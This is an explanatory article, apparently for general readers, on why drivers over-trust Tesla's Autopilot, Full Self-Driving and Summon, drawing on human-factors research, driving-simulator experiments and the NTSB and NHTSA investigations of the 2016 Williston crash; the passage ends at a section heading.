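# Why drivers over-trust Tesla's Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Summon

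## What these features ask of their users, and what calibrated trust means

Tesla sells software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person watches the road and stands ready to take over. Owners can also use a phone to move a parked car with nobody inside. These features work well most of the time, and many users watch less closely than they should. One explanation is over-trust, which means expecting more of the system than it can deliver. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, encountered the same problem in aircraft, ships and industrial plants long before it reached private cars, and most of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work.

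### One minute on the motorway

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Tesla's driving features are at Level 2, which means they control steering and speed together while the human supervises throughout and remains responsible. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), only features at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task. In a chart for lay readers, printed in SAE Update (2022), the society tells drivers using Level 2 features that "You are driving", even with your feet off the pedals.

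Autopilot is Tesla's name for lane-centring and adaptive cruise control used together. On a dry motorway at 70 mph, a car using it covers almost 1.9 kilometres in a minute. In that time, without the driver touching anything, the car can follow the lane round a long bend, slow down when a van ahead slows, and return to its set speed when the van pulls away.

The driver still has plenty to do. The driver sees brake lights half a kilometre ahead, over the roof of the van, and has to judge whether the car will react in time. A sign warns of roadworks, where temporary lane markings may cross the old ones. A motorcycle is coming up fast on the left. To guard against the car braking late, the driver must brake before it is clear whether the car will. During a two-second look at a phone, the car travels about 63 metres.

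In most such minutes the car needs no help, so the outcome is the same whether the driver watches the road or reads a message. A driver who supervises too little therefore gets no sign of it unless something goes wrong.

*Levels of Automation*, from the car industry group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says the driving task includes steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the vehicle and the road, and deciding when to change lanes, turn or signal. Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates. Tesla's larger package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, makes turns and follows a route. Drivers using FSD have less to do by hand, but they must monitor the vehicle and the road as much as before, and this is now nearly their whole job.

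A system's level defines who is responsible for what, not how capable the system is, according to an interviewee in Popular Science's *The 6 terms you need to know to understand self-driving cars*. To know where a system works well, a driver needs to know its operational design domain, the roads, speeds and conditions for which its engineers designed it. SAE Update describes the typical Level 2 domain as free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather. Tesla offers FSD for a much wider domain, "any type of roadway" including city streets, on its sales page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. But Tesla also warns, in the owner's manual section *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, that drivers may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. These difficult places are inside the domain, so the driver has to recognise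 each one on the way in.

### What Tesla sells now

Tesla made Autopilot standard in April 2019 and stopped offering it on new cars in January 2026. New cars still have Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and a following distance. A buyer who wants the car to steer as well has to subscribe to FSD, which Tesla stopped offering as a one-time purchase in February 2026.

| Feature | What the car does | Who supervises, from where | The user's control | Status, end of 2026 |
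|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Keeps its lane, speed and following distance | Driver, at the wheel | Steering wheel and pedals | Older cars only |
| FSD (Supervised) | Drives a route on nearly all roads | Driver, at the wheel | Steering wheel and pedals | Subscription |
| Autopark | Steers into a parallel or perpendicular space | Driver, at the wheel | Screen to choose the space; wheel and brake to interrupt | In the FSD package |
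| Dumb Summon | Moves straight forward or back | User, outside the car | Phone button: hold to move, release to stop | In the FSD package |
| Actually Smart Summon | Drives to the user or a chosen spot, steering round obstacles | User, outside the car, up to 85 metres away | Phone button: hold to move, release to stop | In the FSD package |

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in December 2026 that Full Self-Driving (FSD) had 1.7 million paying customers. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that figure alongside Tesla's quarterly counts, which rose from 1.04 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.74 million a year later, and gives the price as $99 a month. The count combines subscribers with owners who paid outright, and it doesn't measure how often either group uses the system. Tesla renamed the product Tesla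 Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Tesla still sells it as Full Self-Driving in the United States.

Summon requires an unusual kind of supervision because the user is outside the car and can respond to a mistake only by letting go of the button. InsideEVs' *How Does Tesla's Summon Feature Work?* gives the range as 85 metres, citing the owner's manual. Tesla shows some of the car's camera feeds in the app but still recommends a direct line of sight. Somebody standing at a shop door must judge the gap between a distant bumper and a post and release the button in time, and low-speed collisions have followed.

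### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work on the subject takes its definitions, describes trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, human or machine, expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. A driver who was on the phone when the car crashed may have trusted it too much, but that is an inference from the driver's behavior.

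Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect trust to behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Workload, lack of time and the person's confidence in their own skill, among other things, can interfere with this process. So a driver may trust FSD but leave it off because the trip is too short to bother. Another driver may doubt it and still look down at a phone because it buzzed. More information about the system's limits would do little for this second driver, who already knows them.

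Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust in automated vehicles* that researchers can observe trust only through its effects. A crash investigator can establish from a car's data that the driver had not steered or braked, but needs further evidence to determine whether the driver believed the car would handle the situation, was tired, or had stopped thinking about it.

Lee and See mostly treat reliance as a choice between engaging the automation and leaving it off, though they admit this is a simplification. In a Level 2 car, it leaves out what matters most, which is how closely the driver supervises the system. Two drivers can both have FSD switched on while one scans the junction ahead and the other looks at the scenery. It makes more sense to measure reliance on such systems by how much of the checking the driver has given up.

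### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Suppose a car's self-driving ability rates 9 out of 10 on motorways and 3 out of 10 in car parks. Lee and See distinguish three properties of trust, and these invented scores help show how the properties differ.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. A driver who rates the car 9 on the motorway, where its capability is also 9, is well calibrated. If the same driver rates it 9 in the car park, where its capability is 3, trust exceeds capability by six points, which is over-trust. A driver who rates it 4 on the motorway trusts it too little, which Lee and See call distrust.

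*Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. A cautious owner might rate their trust in the car at 6 on the motorway and 5 in the car park. The owner correctly trusts it more on the motorway, but their trust drops by only one point when the car's capability drops by six. They therefore trust the car too little on the motorway and too much in the car park, yet would seem quite sensible to anyone who asked only for their overall opinion.

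*Specificity* concerns what exactly the owner trusts. An owner with high functional specificity has one opinion of FSD and another of Summon, because the two have different records. An owner with low specificity has a single opinion of "the Tesla" and applies it both on the motorway and in the car park. Lee and See add that specificity is also temporal, so trust should follow changes from one moment to the next. A car that deserved a 9 at noon may deserve much less at dusk, with the sun low in the windscreen, and a driver whose trust reflects the past month's average will miss that change.

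Low specificity seems the most likely of these faults in a Tesla owner because of the information owners have to go on. According to Lee and See, people base trust on what the automation does (its performance), how it works (its process) and why its designers built it (its purpose). An FSD driver sees plenty of the system's performance, nearly all of it good and much of it on the same few roads. The process is a set of neural networks that few owners could inspect or understand. Owners learn about the purpose from the product's name, the advertising and the manual, which conflict.

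Walker and colleagues argue that both researchers and developers should aim for calibrated trust, never for the highest trust they can get, so that a driver's reliance matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. They concede that in practice people assess calibration case by case and rarely measure it. Lee and See draw perfect calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, but there is no common unit for the two axes. A driver asleep at 70 mph has clearly over-trusted a Level 2 system, but it is much harder to say how much an attentive driver should trust FSD at a given roundabout.

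### Misuse, disuse and the job left over

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for what people do with automation. *Use* is voluntarily switching a system on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Lee and See apply the term even to people who break the system's assumptions inadvertently. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the people who work with it, leaving them whatever tasks remain.

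False alarms can outnumber true ones partly because the dangers that warning systems are built to detect are rare. If a danger is present in one moment out of 10,000, a system that detects it 99 per cent of the time and sounds wrongly in 1 per cent of safe moments will give about 100 false alarms for every true one. A driver who learns to ignore the system, or turns it off, is responding reasonably but will be unprotected when the danger is real. Designers who set the threshold without considering how rare the danger is are partly responsible.

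Abuse, the least quoted of the four terms, is a reason to look for the cause of a crash in the design as well as in the driver's behavior. If a design gives people a task they are known to do badly, their failure is partly a result of the design. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, made the classic case for this view in *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks nobody knew how to automate and gains two new ones, monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

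People are poor monitors. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is also hard. Manual skill fades when it goes unused, and an operator who has not been controlling the process lacks an up-to-date picture of its state. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", because the company asks the person to check a machine that it installed to do the job better than the person can.

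A motorway offers more to look at than a steady row of dials, so the half-hour figure does not establish a limit for drivers. Bainbridge's point about time applies more strongly to drivers, who may have only seconds to work out what is happening, while plant operators may have several minutes. She held that the response to failures that unfold within seconds must be automatic, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. In a Level 2 car, the driver still has to handle many failures of this kind.

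The irony of asking people to check a better performer may also apply to FSD, which Tesla requires its users to supervise. After long-term use of a 2026 Model Y, a tester at Edmunds judged FSD better at driving than a typical 16-year-old beginner and probably better than many other motorists. Pilots get some preparation for this kind of work. *What Do We Tell Drivers* (Casner, 2019) describes it as standard practice to teach them what happens when people and machines are combined. Tesla makes car owners responsible for learning the limits of its features themselves.

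Defaulting to suspicion has risks too. Lee and See recall paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Someone who grips the wheel and second-guesses every movement of FSD may similarly be driving and supervising at once.

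Trusting a Level 2 system too much is more dangerous than trusting it too little. According to SAE Update, carmakers mostly advertise these systems as a convenience, so a driver who gives up on one loses mainly comfort, whereas too much trust can cause a death. Too little trust matters more with safety features. An owner who tires of false alarms and switches off automatic emergency braking loses protection against their own lapses.

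## Experiments on people who supervise a reliable machine

Ten years after Bainbridge argued that people make poor monitors, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested a similar claim in a simulated cockpit. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people supervised a computer that caught many, but not all, of the faults in an aircraft's systems. The computer's failure rate stayed constant for some people and changed every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant failure rate were missing substantially more of the computer's failures than the others were.

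Pilots and investigators already called this sort of lapse complacency, though loosely. Researchers now use *automation complacency* to mean checking an automated system less than its failures warrant. They usually infer it from the faults people miss, but not everyone accepts the inference.

### Four dials and a green light

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a 1992 report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes what appears to be the first of the two experiments. Twenty-four adults sat at a computer with three tasks on the screen, each in its own window. In the first, they used a joystick to keep a target in the centre. In the second, they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, while pumps occasionally cut out. The computer handled the third task, which showed four dials for temperature and pressure.

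Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the dials moved off center. If the computer detected this fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. Such a miss was a silent failure, meaning that the system gave no warning of it.

For the constant-reliability group, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 per cent) for half of this group and 9 (56.25 per cent) for the other half. For the variable-reliability group, it alternated between these two rates from one block to the next. The experimenters told everybody to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. They also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch any faults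 it missed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. The variable group detected significantly more failures in all 11 later blocks, and its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block. The constant group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters shut the automation off to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant group then improved but still did not match the variable group.

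Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People who had to catch seven faults in each block did no better than people who had to catch two. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people often form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and then stop revising it. A fixed view is harder to keep when the machine's reliability keeps changing.

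The finding about the level of reliability is weaker than the one about consistency. Dividing the constant group in two left few people at each level, and with only two failures in a block, a participant could score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference. These results don't imply that engineers should make machines less reliable or more erratic. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey ran a similar flight simulation with alarms at four levels of reliability, from 68.75 to 93.75 per cent. Every group with alarms did better at the task the alarms supported than a group without them, and the most reliable alarms gave the best results.

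An attentive operator can more than make up for a computer that fails three and a half times as often, though. If an operator has the better computer, which misses two of the 16 faults, and catches neither, two faults go uncorrected. If another operator has the worse computer, which misses seven, and catches 80 per cent of those, only 1.4 faults go uncorrected on average.

In the second experiment, participants had only the dials to watch. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants then detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. So the faults were easy enough to see, but people had trouble detecting them when they had other work to do at the same time.

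### Why people missed the faults

The oldest explanation is the *vigilance decrement*: people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarine echoes late in a watch. He asked people to watch a pointer step round a blank clock face and report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They detected noticeably fewer jumps after the first half hour, and Bainbridge's half-hour figure comes from this work.

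Watching the dials and nothing else produced the best results even though it was the most monotonous job, so declining vigilance can't be the whole explanation. But the sessions lasted only 30 minutes and contained several failures each, so we can infer little from them about someone who watches for three hours and sees no failures.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed poor monitoring of automation to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks to do shift their attention from the one the machine seems to be handling to those that will go wrong without them. This is most likely when the workload is high, the automation is very reliable and its failures are rare. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that ordinary practice does not remove the problem, though experiencing the automation's failures may help.

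A driver using a Level 2 system has no assigned task besides supervising it, so driving looks more like the second experiment than the first. But attention can drift even without a second task. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a driving simulator and gave them no film or game to pass the time. When the automation was driving, people looked for long periods at the tablet that displayed its status. Real drivers also have their phones to distract them.

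In a 2005 study, Metzger and Parasuraman tracked the eye movements of air traffic controllers who had an automated aid for spotting aircraft on conflicting paths. Controllers who missed a conflict that the aid had failed to flag had looked at the radar display less often. This supports the view that people look less at a task they have handed to a machine. But in other experiments, people looked straight at the critical information and still failed to register it, which Parasuraman and Manzey also attributed to withdrawn attention. Eye-tracking therefore can't show whether someone who looked at the information was checking it.

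Moray and Inagaki raised a different objection in 2000. They argued that someone who rarely checks a reliable machine may be using their time well, and that even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal supervisor would check and show that the person checked less often.

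The dial experiment can illustrate their point. Each fault stayed on the screen for ten seconds. A participant who glanced at the dials every ten seconds would catch every failure, and one who glanced every 20 seconds would catch about half. With the better computer, the first participant makes 60 glances in ten minutes to catch two failures, and the second makes 30 glances to catch one. Whether the extra 30 glances are worth it depends on how serious a missed fault is and how the glances affect the joystick task. The experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so those who neglected the dials could say they had followed instructions.

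The 1992 results partly answer this objection. The variable group caught more failures without doing significantly worse at the joystick or the fuel task, so people in the constant group seem to have had attention to spare and could have checked more often with little effect on their other tasks. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the experimenters did not calculate an ideal rate of checking. The objection is weaker on the road, where a missed failure can kill someone and most glances ahead have very little downside for the driver. It still applies to claims about how much checking is enough, because that depends on how often the car fails and how bad the consequences are.

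### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Researchers at Volvo Cars tested whether inattention is the only problem, in which case a car could solve it by making its driver look at the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom were test drivers or worked on driving automation. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo SUV that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved round an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, which left the participant about three seconds to respond. Participants could also have seen the object from a bend 14 seconds earlier, before the car in front hid it again.

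In the first experiment, 30 drivers received very little instruction. The experimenters told them that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it, and asked them to keep their hands off the wheel. The car gave no reminders to pay attention. Eleven drivers took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, including time with their eyes closed. The longest lapse lasted 39.6 seconds, while the driver gazed at the centre of the steering wheel. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, and only one driver steered before it did.

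In the second experiment, 16 drivers read a two-page manual that explained the car's limits and made them responsible for safety. A reminder appeared on the instrument display when a driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, and after seven seconds the car also slowed gently. A researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered the reminders. Drivers now looked at the road more consistently. Nobody looked away for more than eight seconds and nobody reported extreme sleepiness.

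This time the car did not brake for the rubbish bag, and five of the 16 drivers hit it. All five had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but none had touched the steering wheel in the last 15. All 11 drivers who avoided the bag had taken hold of the wheel in the last five seconds.

When the researchers asked the five why they had not acted, the most common answer was that they trusted the car to deal with the bag. One had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would do it. Two had decided not to intervene. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. To avoid a crash, a driver has to see the obstacle, realise that the car will not avoid it, and act in time. A reminder to watch the road helps only with seeing the obstacle. The set-up may have made it especially hard to realise that the car would not avoid the bag, because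 after copying the car in front for half an hour, it might reasonably have seemed likely to copy its swerve as well.

The third experiment added much more thorough instruction. About a week before the drive, 60 people attended a class with slides and videos, which explained that the car would not brake for certain obstacles. All of them got reminders to watch the road, and half also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed with their eyes on the object. That total includes five of the 16 drivers in the second experiment (31 per cent) and 16 of the 60 in the third (27 per cent). The class may have helped a little, but the second experiment had too few drivers to tell.

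An earlier failure didn't protect every driver either. In the second experiment, the car had drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. The car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. Drivers who waited could have concluded that the car makes mistakes or, equally, that it corrects them.

### How far trust explains the crashes

In the second experiment, the five drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, while those who avoided the bag rated it at 3.45. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a set of slides by a Volvo Cars researcher, charts the same kind of rating for all 21 drivers who crashed and the 55 who did not. These ratings don't establish that trust caused the crashes, because the drivers filled in the questionnaire after the event. Drivers who sat still while the car hit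 the bag may have explained their inaction by saying that they trusted the car, and having to rescue the car gave the others a new reason to doubt it.

Ratings collected before a drive avoid this problem, and the one recent experiment that used them found no such link. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, gave 30 young men a trust questionnaire and then put them in a desktop simulator. Their answers were not reliably related to changes in their reaction speed, accuracy or monitoring between a Level 4 system, which handles the whole driving task, and a Level 2 system. General trust in a system seems to predict a driver's behaviour less well than what the driver expects the car to do about a particular obstacle. That would also explain why Volvo's reminders, which were not about the obstacle, did not prevent the crashes.

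Some of the drivers who hit the bag pointed out that this was a controlled test and that hitting it was probably not dangerous. They also had a backup safety driver in the car. These drivers might have taken over sooner on a public road.

The Volvo experiments also had no group that drove by hand, so they cannot show how many people would have hit the bag without automation. Simulator studies have made that comparison. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers who supervised a Level 2 system made their first evasive move significantly later than when they drove themselves, and came closer in time to a collision. When driving by hand, most of them acted before the hazard had fully developed. Tang and colleagues found that participants braked about 1.05 seconds later with the Level 2 system than in manual driving. At 70 mph a car covers 33 metres in that time.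 However, their scoring penalised unnecessary braking in the Level 2 condition, which gave participants a reason to hesitate and may explain part of the delay.

Volvo researchers have continued this work. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) looked more closely at whether having hands on the wheel matters. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) presented an algorithm for predicting crashes of this kind. They are difficult to predict because a driver who is about to crash and one who is about to steer away may both be looking at the road in the last few seconds.

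### Trust after a failure

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured how long drivers stay wary after seeing the car make a serious mistake. They put 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving in a simulator with a Level 3 system, which lets the driver do something else but requires them to take over when prompted. Participants could watch YouTube on a tablet, but they also had to deal with failures that happened without warning. Eight times in each 15-minute drive, an experimenter asked them over an intercom how much they trusted the system at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

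The first drive took place in sunshine with a reliable system. In the second drive there was heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. Participants also believed that half their payment depended on how well this drive went. They responded sensibly to the added risk:

| Measure (average) | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
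| Manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

In the third drive the car twice swerved right into the neighbouring lane, for about 20 seconds each time, early in the drive for half the participants and late for the other half. Trust fell by an average of 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, which is not a significant difference. In the early group, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended and had fully recovered by the end of the drive. Participants also watched the road more when the failure began, but they soon went back to the video, and by the end of the drive they were watching the road about as much as at the beginning.

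Ebinger and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, because trust followed the system's performance from moment to moment. They suggest helping drivers regain trust sooner, so that they do not lose the benefits of the automation for longer than necessary. The recovery of trust could also be a mistake, because nobody had repaired the car or explained what went wrong. Participants knew only that it had veered into another lane twice in a quarter of an hour, and a few minutes without another fault are weak evidence that it would not do so again. By Lee and See's standard of temporal specificity, a pause in an unexplained fault may not justify a return to full trust.

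These drivers were allowed to look away, so the amount of monitoring in this experiment does not carry over to a Level 2 car, but the speed at which their extra caution faded may well. An FSD user who is frightened at a junction will probably drive for a while without another fright, so it matters how long the extra caution lasts. In the simulator it lasted minutes. The swerves were also impossible to overlook, whereas a driver whose car fails to detect a motorcyclist who happens to be out of its way gets no warning that it might miss the next one.

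### Silent failures and the feeling of control

George, Suryana and colleagues studied that kind of error in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, recruited at Delft University of Technology, wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands. The simulated car drove along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h and repeatedly moved into the opposite lane to overtake slower traffic. Participants could steer but not brake. On every automated drive, the car took a path that would hit a motorcyclist, as if it had not detected the rider, and gave no warning. The experimenters had told participants the system was still in development and that they must intervene when it behaved unsafely.

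Each participant did one drive by hand and eight with automation, using two ways of sharing the wheel. Under *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, so the driver feels how the automation is steering and can keep correcting it. Under *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. The automation gives way when the driver turns the wheel with more than a small force, and gradually takes over again once the driver eases off for more than a second.

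Drivers reacted sooner to the silent failure under haptic shared control than under traded control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They also had more time left before a possible collision and never had to turn the wheel as hard. This is plausibly because they were already steering when the failure began, while drivers under traded control had to notice the problem before they started steering.

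After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how far they had felt sufficiently in control. Slower reactions were associated with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. The association was modest but statistically significant.

Haptic shared control gave drivers both a stronger sense of control and faster reactions. This counts against complacency as an explanation, since drivers who relaxed because they felt in control should have reacted more slowly. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction needs a bigger turn of the wheel, which feels more like being in charge than a small early correction does. They haven't tested this. If they are right, a driver who narrowly rescues the car could become more confident in their ability to supervise it, when the close call should have made them less confident.

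Participants also tended to feel responsible for the driving under both arrangements, even though they reacted later under traded control. Telling people that they are responsible may therefore convince them without making them quicker to act. George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they tested a small group of similar people and measured each feeling with a single question.

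### What simulators cannot show

A failure in a simulator can't injure anyone, and George and colleagues warn that people may feel safer and take more risks there than on a road. Ebinger and colleagues tried to compensate by putting money at stake, but losing half a participant's fee is much less serious than crashing at 130 km/h. But people who know that researchers are watching may try harder than they would alone in their own car. These two effects work in opposite directions, so nobody can simply adjust the laboratory figures to estimate behavior in real traffic.

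The failures are also far too frequent, since experimenters need people to meet one before the session ends.

| Experiment | How often the automation failed |
|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, better computer | Twice in 10 minutes |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, worse computer | 7 times in 10 minutes |
| Victor and colleagues, second experiment | Twice in 30 minutes |
| Ebinger and colleagues, third drive | Twice in about 15 minutes |
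| George and colleagues | Once in each drive of about 103 seconds |

Laboratory experiments may overestimate how closely people watch a system that nearly always works. If a car made one dangerous mistake in every 300 hours of driving, an experimenter would need an average of 600 half-hour sessions to see one. A participant in the Delft simulator learned within minutes that the car could hit a motorcyclist, and so had good reason to watch for the next one. An owner whose car fails once in 300 hours has months of uneventful driving in which to learn that watching seems unnecessary.

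The participants were mostly students, university staff or a carmaker's employees rather than typical owners, and many had never used driving automation. They had not chosen the system, paid for it or followed its progress through software updates. The longest experiment gave people about two hours with the automation, which is too little time to show how their habits would change over weeks of commuting on the same road.

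## Autopilot crash investigations, from the 2016 Florida death to the 2023 recall

Owners who miss a failure on public roads can die, unlike the participants in these experiments. Two American agencies have investigated crashes in which a Tesla was steering itself and its driver did not step in. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out the probable causes of accidents and recommends changes, but cannot require them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can require a manufacturer to recall cars with a safety defect.

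NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board both investigated a fatal 2016 crash in Florida and drew different conclusions about Autopilot. NHTSA later reviewed 956 other crashes, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars.

### The Williston crash

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was travelling east in his Tesla Model S on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was high behind him. An oncoming truck turned left across his path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver. The car ran on for about 277 metres, through two fences and into a utility pole.

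The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) uses the car's records of the whole trip, which Tesla decoded. The driver's last action was to raise the cruise control's set speed to 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. He did not brake or steer after that. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car sensed his hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The longest it went without sensing them was nearly six minutes.

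Seven times during the trip, the display showed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel. Six of those times, he responded only after a chime sounded, but always before the second, louder chime. That was enough to keep Autopilot running under the standard Tesla had built into the car.

The car did not detect the truck. Autopilot did not slow the car, the collision warning gave no alert and the automatic emergency braking did not operate. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains why. Tesla had designed the emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions, and it worked only if the camera and the radar both detected something in the way. The camera system recognised vehicles by comparing them with a large set of images of the backs of vehicles, so the side of a trailer did not match. The radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the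 truck was crossing.

Other makers' cars had the same weakness. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and none said its braking systems up to the 2016 model year could handle crossing traffic. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

This was a silent failure, like the faults the computer missed in the dial experiment. The driver also had little chance to learn beforehand that the car could not recognise a trailer from the side. The cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times on that trip, so he may well have watched it slow down for traffic. Someone could see that every day for a year without discovering this limitation.

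The NTSB calculated that he and the truck driver could have seen each other from 345 metres away, which gave them up to 10.4 seconds to react. NHTSA's reconstruction gave at least seven seconds. Both figures measure how long the truck was in view, and it was plainly a danger for less time than that. A witness driving behind the truck saw the Tesla come over a rise in the road before the truck began to turn.

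Seven seconds would still have been plenty of time to stop. At 74 mph a car covers about 232 metres in seven seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 128 metres to stop. The Tesla driver could have waited three seconds to see what the truck would do and still have stopped short of it.

Investigators could not establish why the driver did nothing. They found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs, and no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, although his phone and one laptop were too damaged to examine conclusively.

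### No defect, but a design that contributed

NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect or any incident in which Tesla's systems had failed to perform as designed. That result followed largely from the standard it applied, since neither Tesla nor its competitors had designed their cars to brake for crossing trucks, and Tesla's owner's manual told drivers to stay fully attentive.

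NHTSA did consider inattention, and described distractions of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable". Because a risk from foreseeable misuse can legally count as a defect, the agency ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse its engineers had considered. They had considered drivers who stopped paying attention and drivers who fell asleep. NHTSA accepted that Tesla's safeguards dealt with the unreasonable part of this risk. Tesla had tightened those safeguards four months after the crash, with earlier warnings and a lockout for drivers who kept ignoring the warnings.

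NHTSA also reported that the crash rate of the cars it studied fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The drop is weak evidence of how using Autopilot affects safety, because the comparison covers all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. In the same period, Tesla was improving the emergency braking through software updates, and owners were getting used to their cars. Only about a third of the cars had been driven at all before the installation.

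Eight months later the NTSB concluded that the probable causes of the crash were the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use Autopilot where Tesla advised against it.

The manual said that Autosteer was for highways with entry and exit ramps, where trucks cannot turn across the traffic. US-27A has ordinary junctions, but the driver could still switch Autopilot on there. Tesla's software classed the road as "preferred" and would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph. A driver who went by what the car allowed, rather than by the manual, would have concluded that Autopilot was suitable for the road.

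The agencies agreed on almost all the facts, but NHTSA was looking for a defect, while the NTSB was looking for everything that had helped cause the crash. A car can work as designed and still leave its driver with a job that people do badly, which is the problem Bainbridge described in process plants. NHTSA came close to this view in a footnote, writing that because drivers do not always read manuals, manufacturers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind".

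The NTSB inferred the driver's overreliance from how he had used Autopilot, with his hands off the wheel for minutes at a time and on roads that the manual ruled out. This evidence does not establish what he believed about the car. The NTSB said that he either did not know of the manual's guidance or did not heed it.

### The same crash, three years later

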